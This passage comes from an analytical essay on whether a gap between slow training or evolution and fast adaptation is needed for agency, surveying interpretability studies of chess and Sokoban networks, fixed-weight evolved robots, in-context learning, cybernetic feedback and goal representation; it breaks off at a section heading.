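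In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 internal features that most affected that move's probability. On average, only 7.05% of the combined features belonged to both sets, though random sets would have shared just 0.17%. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel and to compare them mainly at the end, when it turns their scores into probabilities. Image classifiers make a similarly limited comparison when they turn the scores of many labels into probabilities, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers are not, in general, optimizers.

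*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), gives a further reason to doubt that the original Leela network is a learned optimizer. For each layer, they read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. In 97.0% of them, the network's own estimate of the winning chances was higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move it chose.

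Sandmann and colleagues traced the errors to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. When they shifted the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So look-ahead influences the output, but the preference for safe moves can override it. In these puzzles, then, the network did not behave like an optimizer in the narrow sense, which chooses whatever scores highest on its internal objective.

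Language models that write out their reasoning may have a similar problem. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) turned such reasoning into trees of possible moves, then tested which way of using a tree best predicted the model's move. It concluded that the models did not act on the deeper parts of their search. A written record of planning is therefore not enough to show that the plan determined the action.

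### A network that learned to plan

The evidence for planning is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. Unlike Leela's network, it is recurrent, meaning it carries activations forward from one step to the next.

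Bush and colleagues require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To test whether the network formed plans, they trained probes to predict from the activations for each square whether the player would later step onto it, or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

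For the third condition, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the network took the long route to solve the level when they altered the activations in its last layer.

| Type of level | Activations altered using trained probes | Activations altered using random probes |
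|---|---|---|
| Two routes for the player | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Two routes for a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the network's behaviour, which strong play could not have shown. Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve more levels when they get extra time. That is more suggestive than strong play, but learned rules of thumb might also explain it. The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, was weaker and came mainly from examples in which the network's plan began with a blocked route and then changed to a longer one that worked.

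Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly filled this gap by working out how a similar network builds its plans:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned connections extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
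4. Where two paths for the same box conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

When the team erased what the network had stored about paths from earlier steps, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the rest of its stored activations reduced the share by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the team used what it had learned about the mechanism to make the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

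Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that some learned optimizers act as agents, and that this network is one of them. Their case is good, but the narrow definition requires an objective represented inside the system. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, yet the strength of a path's activation does not reflect the path's length. Short paths usually win only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the team could use this fact to make the network choose a longer one. The network does compare options, and activation strength works as a rough score, but part of its preference comes from the timing of the process rather than from the score.

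### What the fixed policies refute

The Sokoban network is the kind of nested system that the necessity claim covers, because training shaped the whole network, including the part that plans. But its weights stay fixed while it plays, so it has no second learning process and no gap between two rates of learning. Calling the gap infinitely large doesn't rescue the claim. A system that never adapts has, if anything, an infinitely long adaptation timescale, which would be longer than the timescale of its training.

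A fixed policy, like the reflex that never changes, can be a counterexample only to the looser sufficiency claim, that any fast product of a slow process is an agent. The definition of an agent determines which fixed policies are counterexamples to which claim.

| What an agent needs | Fixed policies that refute loose sufficiency | Fixed policies that refute necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Thermostats, missiles, image classifiers | The Sokoban network, with the reservation about its objective |
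| Control of its surroundings | Image classifiers | The Sokoban network, Leela's network, simple trained controllers |
| Standards that come from the system itself | All the machines and networks above | A cell that steers by one unchanging rule |

A broader definition of "agent" counts more fixed policies as agents, which makes necessity easier to refute and loose sufficiency harder to refute. The last row uses the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues, which excludes the Sokoban network but includes a cell whose evolved steering rule never changes.

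The best defence of the necessity claim is that planning is a kind of adaptation. After standing still for five steps, the Sokoban network may respond to the same board with a better move. Training took 250 million steps, so counting this change as adaptation would restore a gap, with a ratio of about 50 million. The defence doesn't cover Leela's network when it sees only the current position, because it responds to that position the same way every time. The defence also makes adaptation very common. Training could produce a network that calculates square roots by improving a guess over several passes. By the same reasoning, that network would adapt far faster than training changed it, and it would be a counterexample to the sufficiency claim because it has the gap but isn't an agent.

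## Simulations that vary or remove the gap

In a simulation, a researcher can set how fast each part of a system changes and then see what the system can still do. Nobody set the speeds of the Sokoban network or the guppy for this purpose. The simulations involve two kinds of gap. The first, which the necessity claim is about, is between the process that produces a network, such as evolution or training, and the learning that the network does afterwards. The second is inside the running network, between the parts that store what it has learned and the parts that drive its behaviour. Most of the experiments change only the second gap.

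### Learning with fixed connections

Neural networks usually learn by changing the strength of their connections. According to Blynel's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, Yamauchi and Beer used simulated evolution in 1994 to produce small networks that learned short sequences of zeros and ones from a reward signal without changing the strength of any connection. Blynel extended the method to simulated robots in mazes.

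Each neuron i in these networks has a state γ_i, which changes according to

τ_i dγ_i/dt = −γ_i + Σ_j w_ij A_j + Σ_k w_ik I_k

Here A_j is the output of neuron j, I_k is the reading of sensor k, and each w is a connection strength. The time constant τ_i determines how slowly neuron i responds to its inputs. Evolution sets the connection strengths and time constants, which stay fixed during the robot's life while only the neurons' activity changes.

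The harder of Blynel's two tasks used a T-shaped maze with a reward zone in one arm. The robot had five trials with the reward in the same place. In the first, it had time to explore both arms. In the other four, it had half as long, and the wrong arm contained a poison zone that killed it. The robot detected the reward through a floor sensor, which fed into the network like any other sensor. After 200 generations, six of the ten evolutionary runs had produced robots that succeeded in all 20 test trials. The best robots in the other four runs succeeded in about 16.

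Blynel traced one successful robot's memory to a single neuron. At the end of the first trial, its state was −1.27 if the reward was on the left and 2.11 if it was on the right. Blynel then put the robot in the maze with no prior experience and set this neuron's state by hand to values from −2.5 to 2.5. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. This is good evidence that the neuron held the memory, because changing its state was enough to change the turn.

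An invented neuron shows how activity can last. Suppose that the neuron excites itself through a connection of strength 5 and receives a constant input of −2.5 from elsewhere. Its output rises from 0 to 1 along the curve σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ), so

τ dγ/dt = −γ + 5σ(γ) − 2.5

The state stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at −1.78, 0 and 1.78. The middle value is unstable, so the neuron settles at one of the other two. An extra input of 1 that lasts a little over two time constants moves it from the lower value to the upper one, where it stays after the input ends. If the lower value means "turn left" and the upper one "turn right", the network has learned something from a brief signal without changing any connection.

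### Slow activity that nobody designed

Blynel's networks had no separate slow variable for learning. But in the T-maze experiment, the neurons' time constants could evolve to any value up to 50 steps, so some neurons could become much slower than others. A network can therefore evolve a gap that its designer did not build in.

Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey, in *Hebbian Learning using Fixed Weight Evolved Dynamical 'Neural' Networks*, found a gap between fast and slow activity in a network with fixed connection strengths. They evolved small networks of this kind to perform Hebbian learning, in which events that occur together become linked, and analysed the best of the smallest ones. In that network, the fast activity altered the slow activity, which in turn determined how the fast activity behaved near its resting points. The slow activity served the function that connection strengths serve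 in an ordinary network.

Not every memory needs a slow variable. Izquierdo and Harvey (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, evolved fixed-weight agents that searched for food, learned which of two temperatures went with it, and could relearn the link if it changed during their lives. *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks* (Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer, 2008) compared a version of this problem that had a fixed set of temperatures with one in which any temperature in a range might go with food. With the fixed set, the most successful networks worked like a machine that experience switched between a few distinct internal states. With the full range, the internal states formed a continuum.

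The self-exciting neuron keeps its value until a strong enough input arrives, even if its time constant is the same as every other neuron's. So fixed-weight learning doesn't require a gap between time constants, at least when there are only two things to remember. The memory still changes less often than the behaviour, and a defender could count that as a gap, but anything that stores information has this kind of gap, including a light switch, because a record has to outlast the event it records.

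Networks that can change their connections can also fail to form a lasting memory. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano compared fixed-weight networks with plastic ones, whose connections started at small random strengths and could change after every step. Evolution selected the rules for these changes, not the strengths themselves. In a task simpler than the T-maze, a robot moved back and forth along a line and had to remember which end held the reward. The reward switched ends after three trials. Only one of ten runs with plastic networks produced robots that solved this task reliably.

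The plastic networks did better when the robots' sensors became less reliable. In another task, robots had to switch on a light and then go to it. Blynel and Floreano tested them in arenas with darker walls, which reflected less infrared light and so were harder to detect. The fixed-weight networks completed the task in a third of trials with grey walls and one in twenty with black walls. The plastic networks still completed it, but took longer. They also worked on a physical robot, where the fixed-weight networks failed. The two designs differed in other ways, such as how their sensory neurons connected, so plasticity may not explain all of their advantage.

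Blynel and Floreano conclude more generally, from discussions with Inman Harvey and Ezequiel Di Paolo, that a network's behaviour depends on activity multiplied by connection strength, so a designer can make either one change over time. Reacting and learning might then differ only in how fast those changes happen. Speed would matter for telling learning from reacting, but it wouldn't make the slower part an agent.

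None of these experiments removes the gap between evolution and learning. Blynel's T-maze robot learned within a single trial of 360 steps. Evolution took 200 generations, each with a lifetime of up to 4,320 steps, so it took up to 2,400 times as many steps as learning. All these results are therefore consistent with the necessity claim.

### In-context learning as optimization

Fixed-weight learning does not depend on evolution. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, Memmesheimer and colleagues trained the weights of networks in advance and then fixed them. The networks could still learn to imitate new patterns, including chaotic ones, and kept producing them after the teacher's feedback stopped.

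In-context learning in transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, is the best-known modern case. It can be surprisingly close to ordinary training. Take the model that continues a list of house prices and floor areas, and suppose that price y is proportional to area x, so that y = wx. A program could start from w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent to reduce half the total squared error on the listed houses. With step size η, this gives

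w = η Σ y_i x_i

The prediction for a new house with area x is then

ŷ = η Σ y_i (x_i x)

Linear attention can calculate the same sum. Each listed area is a key, each price multiplied by η is a value, and the new area is the query. Suppose the list contains houses with areas 1 and 2 (in hundreds of square metres) and prices 2 and 4 (in hundreds of thousands of dollars). With η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and the prediction for a house with area 3 is 6, which fits the listed prices. The network's weights haven't changed, but its output is the same as a separate program would give after one step of training.

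Simple addition has a weakness. If the same list appears twice, the sum doubles and the predicted price rises to 12. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, describe a variant of linear attention, called DeltaNet, that avoids this by adding only a correction for the current error:

w_new = w + β (y − wx) x

This is one step of gradient descent on half the squared error for a single example. With β = 0.2, w reaches 1.68 after the two houses and 1.95 after a second pass through the list, approaching the correct value of 2. This objective is more substantial than an odometer's because the size of each update depends on how wrong the last prediction was.

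The arithmetic shows what attention can do, but a trained language model may work differently. Most language models use a nonlinear form of attention and many other components, and training may produce some other procedure with similar results. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, point to earlier evidence that networks can carry out familiar learning algorithms in their activity alone and can also discover more efficient ones.

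A network that ran gradient descent internally could reasonably be called a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and the gap between its slow training and its own fast learning would be enormous. That alone would not make it an agent, since gradient descent and line-fitting programs are not agents.

Calling this learning "fixed-weight" is also somewhat arbitrary. Irie and colleagues explain that linear transformers are formally equivalent to an older design, the fast weight programmer, in which a slow network keeps rewriting the weights of a fast one. So whether the weights change depends on whether one describes the memory matrix as activity or as weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove more generally that a large enough network with fixed weights can imitate any network that rewrites its own weights, because it can store those weights in its activity. The reverse is also true.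 A test of agency should therefore give the same result under both descriptions.

### A robot with two speeds

Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, varied a gap directly. A small humanoid robot learned to move a block up and down, left and right, or backwards and forwards, three times each, and to touch the block and clap. The researchers guided its arms through each action, then trained a network to predict the next joint angles and the position of the block. When the robot acted on its own, the predicted angles served as targets for its joints.

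The network updated every 150 milliseconds. It had 60 fast internal units with a time constant of 5 steps (about 0.75 seconds) and 20 slow ones with a time constant of 70 steps (about 10.5 seconds). The researchers chose which action the robot performed by setting the starting state of the slow units. Across five training runs, the robot succeeded in an average of 99% of its tests.

The two groups of units came to function differently. While the robot moved the block up and down, the activity of the fast units repeated with each movement and shifted with the block's position. The activity of the slow units changed gradually, hardly depended on the block's position, and seemed to control the switch from one movement to the next. To test this, Yamashita and Tani taught the robot new sequences, such as moving the block up and down and then left and right, by changing only the slow units' connections.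 The robot learned the sequences perfectly, and the fast units' activity patterns were almost the same as before.

Next they kept the fast time constant at 5 and changed the slow one. At a slow-to-fast ratio of 1 or 2, the network made significantly larger errors on the original actions than at the usual ratio of 14. On the new sequences the difference appeared much larger, and a ratio of 1 was again significantly worse. Ratios above 5 gave better results than the low ones. Yamashita and Tani concluded that having more than one timescale was essential for dividing the work. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* likewise reports that the stability of a robot's actions depended on the timescales in its network.

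This is some of the best evidence that a gap can matter, but it does not fully isolate the gap. With the fast time constant fixed at 5, a ratio of 1 makes every unit fast. The network then lacks both a difference in speed and any slow units to store which action it is performing. Yamashita and Tani argue that a network with a single speed cannot both hold a goal for a long time and track quick movements. If they are right, a network of only slow units should fail too. Training networks with every time constant set to 70, or to a single value between 5 and 70, would test this.

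Two other features of the design may have helped the groups divide the work. Only the slow units received information about the goal, and they had no direct connection to the senses. Both features were the same at every ratio, so they can't explain the differences by themselves, but the gap might have mattered less without them.

Yamashita and Tani suggest that a ratio of about 5 between the slow and fast timescales may work best because a whole action lasts about five times as long as one of the movements in it. If so, the useful gap depends on the structure of the task, and a robot with longer actions made of the same movements would need a larger gap.

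The experiment provides little evidence about the necessity claim, however, because time constants set how fast units respond, not how fast they adapt. The network did not learn while the robot moved, and the original training adjusted the connections of both groups together. The slow units helped a single robot remember what it was doing and did not look like a second agent.

In some recent work, the learning itself runs at two speeds. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) built controllers for simulated walking robots. The connections in these controllers change on two timescales, and either settle at fixed strengths or cycle through a repeating pattern. So two speeds can be a useful design, even if learning is possible without them.

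### Networks that rewrite themselves

Irie and colleagues compared DeltaNet, which has a built-in division between slow and fast weights, with a network that removes the division. DeltaNet has a slow matrix, which stays fixed after training, and a fast matrix, which the slow one keeps updating. The other network has a single matrix that produces both the output and its own updates, so all its weights can change at each step. Both networks had to sort images into five new classes after seeing a few labelled examples. In a second test, the type of image changed partway through, from handwritten characters (Omniglot) to photographs (Mini-ImageNet).

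| Test | Separate slow and fast weights | One self-modifying matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Changing images: characters | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Changing images: photographs | 50.4% | 53.3% |

The single matrix did about as well as the divided design on most tests and somewhat better on photographs after the change. In the second test, its accuracy rose as it learned, from 20.9% on the first photograph from each class, close to the 20% expected from guessing, to 58.0% on the tenth. So a network can learn quickly without separate sets of slow and fast weights.

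Gradient descent still chose the matrix's starting values, however, over a much longer period than the network needed to learn a new set of images. Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without this outer procedure. Their method, called fitness monotonic execution, starts with a random self-modifying network and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a network from the stored collection, favouring those that have earned more reward.
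2. Let it act for a while, changing its own weights as it does so.
3. Add the changed network to the collection.
4. Choose again.

No programmer specifies how the weights should change in response to success or failure. The network makes all the changes itself, and the method only gives some versions more time to run than others. The network has to be built so that each signal helps change many connections, because a layer that connects 100 neurons to 100 others has 10,000 connections but only 100 signals to control them.

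The first test was a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose the better lever. Hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps the best result, did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber infer that the method selected for good ways of changing as well as good behaviour. This is plausible because both methods kept the better solutions but differed in how they produced new ones.

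In a third test, the good and bad levers swapped at random times. Networks that received their reward as an input learned to switch levers after a swap, while those without this input did not. Selection had therefore produced networks that could learn within their lifetimes.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is itself a minimal outer optimizer. It surely is one in Demski's sense of selection, because it tries out networks, evaluates them and favours the better ones. They eliminated the hand-written rule for changing weights but kept the outer process.

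Even so, the method comes closer than the other experiments to what the necessity claim rules out, because self-modification and selection alternate, with no long training period required first. But the two processes may still adapt at different rates. To test the claim properly, one would measure how long selection takes to produce a network that can learn, and how long that network then takes to adjust to a swap. One would then bring the two times together, by speeding up selection or slowing the inner learning, and see whether the inner learner survived.

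### When training produces no learner

A network may not learn during its lifetime even when there is a large gap between training and that lifetime. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied when it does. They trained recurrent networks by gradient descent, changing the weights only between lifetimes. The networks could in principle still learn from experience within a lifetime, without any change to their weights.

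In the simplest task, a network chose between two levers for a lifetime of T pulls. The safe lever always paid 0. The risky one had an average payoff μ, drawn anew for each lifetime from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual payoffs varied around μ with standard deviation σ_l. The best strategy was either never to try the risky lever or to try it n times and then keep whichever lever looked better. Relative to always playing safe, the expected gain from n trials is

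G(n) = −n + (T − n) E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the average cost of the trials. The second is the benefit over the remaining pulls, where μ̂ is the network's estimate of μ.

For example, suppose that σ_p is 1 and that payoffs have no noise, so one pull reveals μ exactly. The risky lever is better in only 16% of lifetimes, and knowing μ gains an average of 0.083 points a pull. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, one trial therefore gains an average of 99 × 0.083 − 1, or about 7.2 points. In a lifetime of 10 pulls, it loses 0.25. Noise can also make learning pointless. If σ_l is 10, no number of trials produces a net gain on average, even in a lifetime of 100 pulls, because the network can't gather enough information in time to use it.

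Lange and Sprekeler trained networks across many combinations of σ_p and σ_l, and the networks' behavior largely matched this theory. Some networks explored and then settled on a lever, while others always took the safe lever, even in lifetimes when the risky one was better. Learning became worthwhile in more conditions as lifetimes grew longer.

Near the boundary between these outcomes, chance could decide which one occurred. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on the same task, differing only in their random starting points, under conditions where exploring was slightly better in theory. One group learned to explore, and the other never tried the risky lever. Both groups had the same slow process and the same lifetime length, but only the group that explored contained an inner learner.

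A second task placed the networks in a small grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest could be in any of 11. Networks with short lifetimes went to the small reward repeatedly. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the largest. When too little time remained to reach a distant reward, the more adaptive networks went to the small one instead.

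All the networks in the grid trained for a million lifetimes, however long each lifetime was, so the ratio of total training time to one lifetime was the same for the networks that explored and those that followed a fixed route. Exploration depended on a lifetime being long enough to make it worthwhile. One therefore can't infer an inner learner from the ratio alone.

The networks that never explored are fixed policies, so they count only against the looser idea that a slow process acting on a fast system will produce a new learner inside it. They also complicate the claim that a gap is evidence of an agent. Anyone using gaps to predict agents first has to show that the fast side adapts at all, which can't be inferred from the speed and duration of training.

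### A learning score is not a measure of agency

These experiments all measured learning or skill. Blynel counted successful trials, Irie and colleagues counted correct labels, Yamashita and Tani measured prediction errors and completed movements, and Lange and Sprekeler counted exploratory pulls. None measured agency directly, so drawing a conclusion about agents from their results requires a further argument.

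A chemical example shows why that argument can't simply be that learners are agents. In *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks*, McGregor, Vasas and colleagues (2012) evolved simulated mixtures of reacting molecules that learned to anticipate one chemical from another. They repeatedly injected a signal chemical S and a second chemical C. In some environments, C reliably followed S, and the mixture had to produce an output chemical after S but before C arrived. In others, S did not predict C, and the mixture had to withhold the output. In nature, C might be a toxin and the output an antidote that takes a lot of resources to make.

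Simpler forms of learning could not solve the harder versions of this task. In one version, C appeared equally often in both environments, and only its timing relative to S differed. In another, the two chemicals always came in pairs, and the mixture had to respond when S usually came first but not when C did. Evolution produced mixtures that succeeded at every version, and the most common solutions relied on only one or two core reactions. Chemical concentrations stored a trace of past injections, while the reaction rules stayed the same.

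These mixtures learn by the definition McGregor and colleagues use, because they store information about the world in their internal state and use it to behave more adaptively. Evolution shaped them over many generations, and they learn within a single test, so they also have a timescale gap. But the researchers decided what to inject and when, and nothing a mixture produced affected later injections. Blynel's robot also learned under fixed rules that evolution had produced, but turning left in the maze changed what it sensed next.

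## What else an agent needs

Blynel's robot, unlike the chemical mixtures, was part of a closed loop in which its actions altered what it sensed and what it sensed altered its actions. Many theories require a closed loop for agency. Others require an internal representation of a goal, or a policy that would have been different if the system's actions had had different consequences. None of these criteria explicitly includes a gap between fast and slow adaptation, but all of them involve time, so they could still implicitly depend in part on one.

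### Purpose as feedback

The modern case for closed loops grew out of a wartime engineering project. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and a goal.

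In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any particular end. They hold that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal help to reduce the remaining error. This view is attractive because feedback lets a system cope with surprises. The torpedo can follow a ship that changes course, whereas a shell would hit that ship only by luck.

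Rosenblueth and colleagues include a case that is awkward for their account. A frog strikes at a fly so quickly that signals from its eyes probably couldn't reach its muscles in time to correct the movement. The strike gets no feedback while it lasts, yet it seems at least as purposeful as anything a thermostat does. But they require signals from the goal only "at some time", and the frog saw the fly before it struck. It can also see whether it missed, and try again.

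That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the answer depend on how long one watches, since the loop is open during a single strike and closed over a morning's hunting. The early cybernetics text *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* points out that every feedback loop has a natural period. The frog's strike is over before its loop can complete one. As with the guided missile, the speed that matters here is how fast the system responds, not how fast it learns or evolves.

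A closed loop can also make things worse. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, who try to lift a glass of water to their mouths. The hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. The room heater from earlier can do the same. Suppose it can cool as well as heat, and that a number k replaces the 0.5 in its rule:

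p_new = p − k (T − 20)

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, the error halves each time, as before. With k = 2.2, a room that starts 10 degrees too cold becomes 12 degrees too hot, then 14.4 degrees too cold, and so on. Both loops are closed, but the second needs a different k, and nothing in the loop can supply it.

### A loop that changes another loop

Ashby's answer was to add a second, slower loop. In what he called an ultrastable system, the fast loop acts on the world. If certain vital variables leave their safe limits, the slower loop changes how the fast one responds. In an animal, the vital variables might include body temperature and blood sugar.

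Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the idea. It works like this:

1. Each of its four units has a magnet that can swing from side to side. The magnet's position sets the current that the unit sends to the other units.
2. The currents that reach a unit push its magnet one way or the other. A movement in one unit therefore disturbs the others, and the effects come back to it. This is the fast loop.
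3. A switch in each unit determines how strongly, and in which direction, an incoming current pushes the magnet.
4. While the magnets stay near the middle, the switches don't move.
5. If a magnet strays too far, its unit's switch moves to another setting. Nothing tells the switch which setting would be better. This is the second loop.
6. The magnets respond to the new setting, and the process repeats until they all stay near the middle.

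Each switch has 25 settings, so the machine has 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations to try. In Demski's terms, the fast loop is control and the second loop is a crude form of selection.

The homeostat seems to support the idea that a gap in speed matters, because it adapts through a slow process acting on a fast one. Some invented numbers help to separate the slowness of the second loop from its function. Suppose one setting in five works, and a working setting takes 3 seconds to bring the magnets back within limits. The second loop will then need five tries on average.

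| When the second loop changes the setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every second, if a magnet is out of limits | It abandons working settings before they can take effect |
| Every 3 seconds, if a magnet is out of limits | It finds a working setting in about 15 seconds |
| Every 5 minutes, if a magnet is out of limits | It finds a working setting in about 25 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes, wherever the magnets are | It finds working settings and then throws them away |

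Two of these loops act every five minutes, but only the one that responds to the magnets is useful, so what a loop does matters more than how slowly it acts. The second loop does have to wait long enough for a setting to succeed or fail. Here that takes only 3 seconds, the same time the fast loop takes to recover, so the ratio between the two is one. Waiting longer just leaves the magnets out of limits for longer.

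The second loop might be much slower in real organisms because it is rarely needed. According to Di Paolo (2006), Ashby thought that many organisms face frequent small disturbances to their main variables and only occasional lasting changes in their circumstances. The fast loop can deal with the small disturbances, which leaves only the lasting changes for the second. A large gap would then reflect how rarely lasting changes occur, and an animal that faced them more often would need a smaller gap.

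The homeostat also doesn't have two adaptation processes at different speeds. Its fast loop responds but doesn't adapt, and a person, not a slower process of adaptation, built its second loop. Whether the machine is an agent is a separate question. It adjusts itself to keep four magnets near the middle, but many people would say it doesn't want them there.

### Representing a goal

The homeostat lacks anything that stands for the outcome it brings about. Ashby later argued, in a paper with Roger Conant, that regulating something requires a model of it. If they are right, a good regulator must represent the world in some sense, but a model of how things are doesn't represent how they ought to be.

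A state can cause an outcome without representing it. In Blynel's T-maze, the value of one neuron determined whether the robot turned left or right, and so whether it reached the reward. That value might have represented the reward's location, or only an instruction to turn left. A researcher could test this by adding a second entrance opposite the first, so that a robot entering there would find the left arm on its right. A robot whose neuron represented the rewarded arm would turn right, while one that had stored an instruction would turn left and miss the reward. A goal representation should lead to whichever action brings about the outcome, and it should be able to persist even if the outcome never occurs.

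Even this may be too easy to satisfy. A thermostat's dial stays at 20 degrees in a cold room and makes the heater switch on or off as needed. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) relates goal representations to the distinction in linguistics and logic between an expression's form and its meaning. The dial's position counts as form, but it is less clear that the position means anything to the thermostat, as opposed to the person who set it.

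The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter standard, on which an internal state must control behaviour *because* of what it indicates, and the system must have learned the connection for itself. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions for an output to count as an action:

- some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment
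- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state
- it learns this partly because of the correlation

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Learning connects that state to pecking because the state correlates with red pellets. The bird then has a reason for pecking, in Dretske's sense. A thermostat's designer made the equivalent connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season, but evolution connected that state to the flowers.

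Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument and raises a different problem. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures from examples with the right answers attached. Patterns of activity inside it came to go with pandas, say, and training connected those patterns to the label "panda" because they went with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. (A heart has a function too, Butlin notes, and isn't an agent.)

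Butlin's solution is to require instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet can't do this, since its label for one picture has no effect on the next. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards that follow their actions, can. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to

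R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room with a prize worth 10 points, while staying outside earns 1 point. All the estimates start at zero, and the system makes the full adjustment each time. The first time it takes the prize, its estimate for taking the prize rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, its estimate for opening the door rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on, it opens the door to reach the prize instead of taking the certain 1 point.

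This is a good account of the difference between a game-playing network and an image classifier. It also adds a requirement to the closed loop. A system's outputs must affect its later inputs, and the system must have learned to use that effect.

Requiring a history means, oddly, that two identical systems can differ in whether they are agents. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained game-playing network. The two networks would play identically, but only the trained one would have learned to play, so only it would be an agent. A defender could accept this, because biologists often assign functions by history too. But then nobody could tell whether a system was an agent just by examining it. The requirement also makes training important, because training supplies the goal. That role depends on what training rewarded, however long the training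 took.

It's also doubtful that Q-learning produces a goal representation. The 9 points attached to the door don't represent what lies behind it. If someone shows the system that the prize is now worthless, without letting it open the door, its estimate for the door stays at 9. A system that could work out what follows from opening the door would stop choosing it at once. Psychologists use a similar test with rats, making a food unpleasant and seeing whether the rats still work for it. Butlin (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, where reinforcement learning can be enough for minimal agency, but systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the consequences of one's actions as the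 essential property of any agent.

That requirement would exclude bacteria. Whether this is a flaw or an advantage depends on whether one thinks bacteria are agents. It would probably include the network that planned its routes in Sokoban, since changing its internal plan changed the route it took. Some theories don't have this requirement. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent by its predictions and preferences and sets aside what it represents internally. These preferences are part of a mathematical description of how the system behaves, so a system can have them without containing any state that stands for a goal.

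Goals may also be hard to identify in animals that have them. Engineers usually decide in advance what a program's inputs describe and what counts as a reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that in living agents both depend on the agent's current goal. If so, a researcher can't first work out how an animal represents its world and then look for the goal separately.

### Would the policy have been different?

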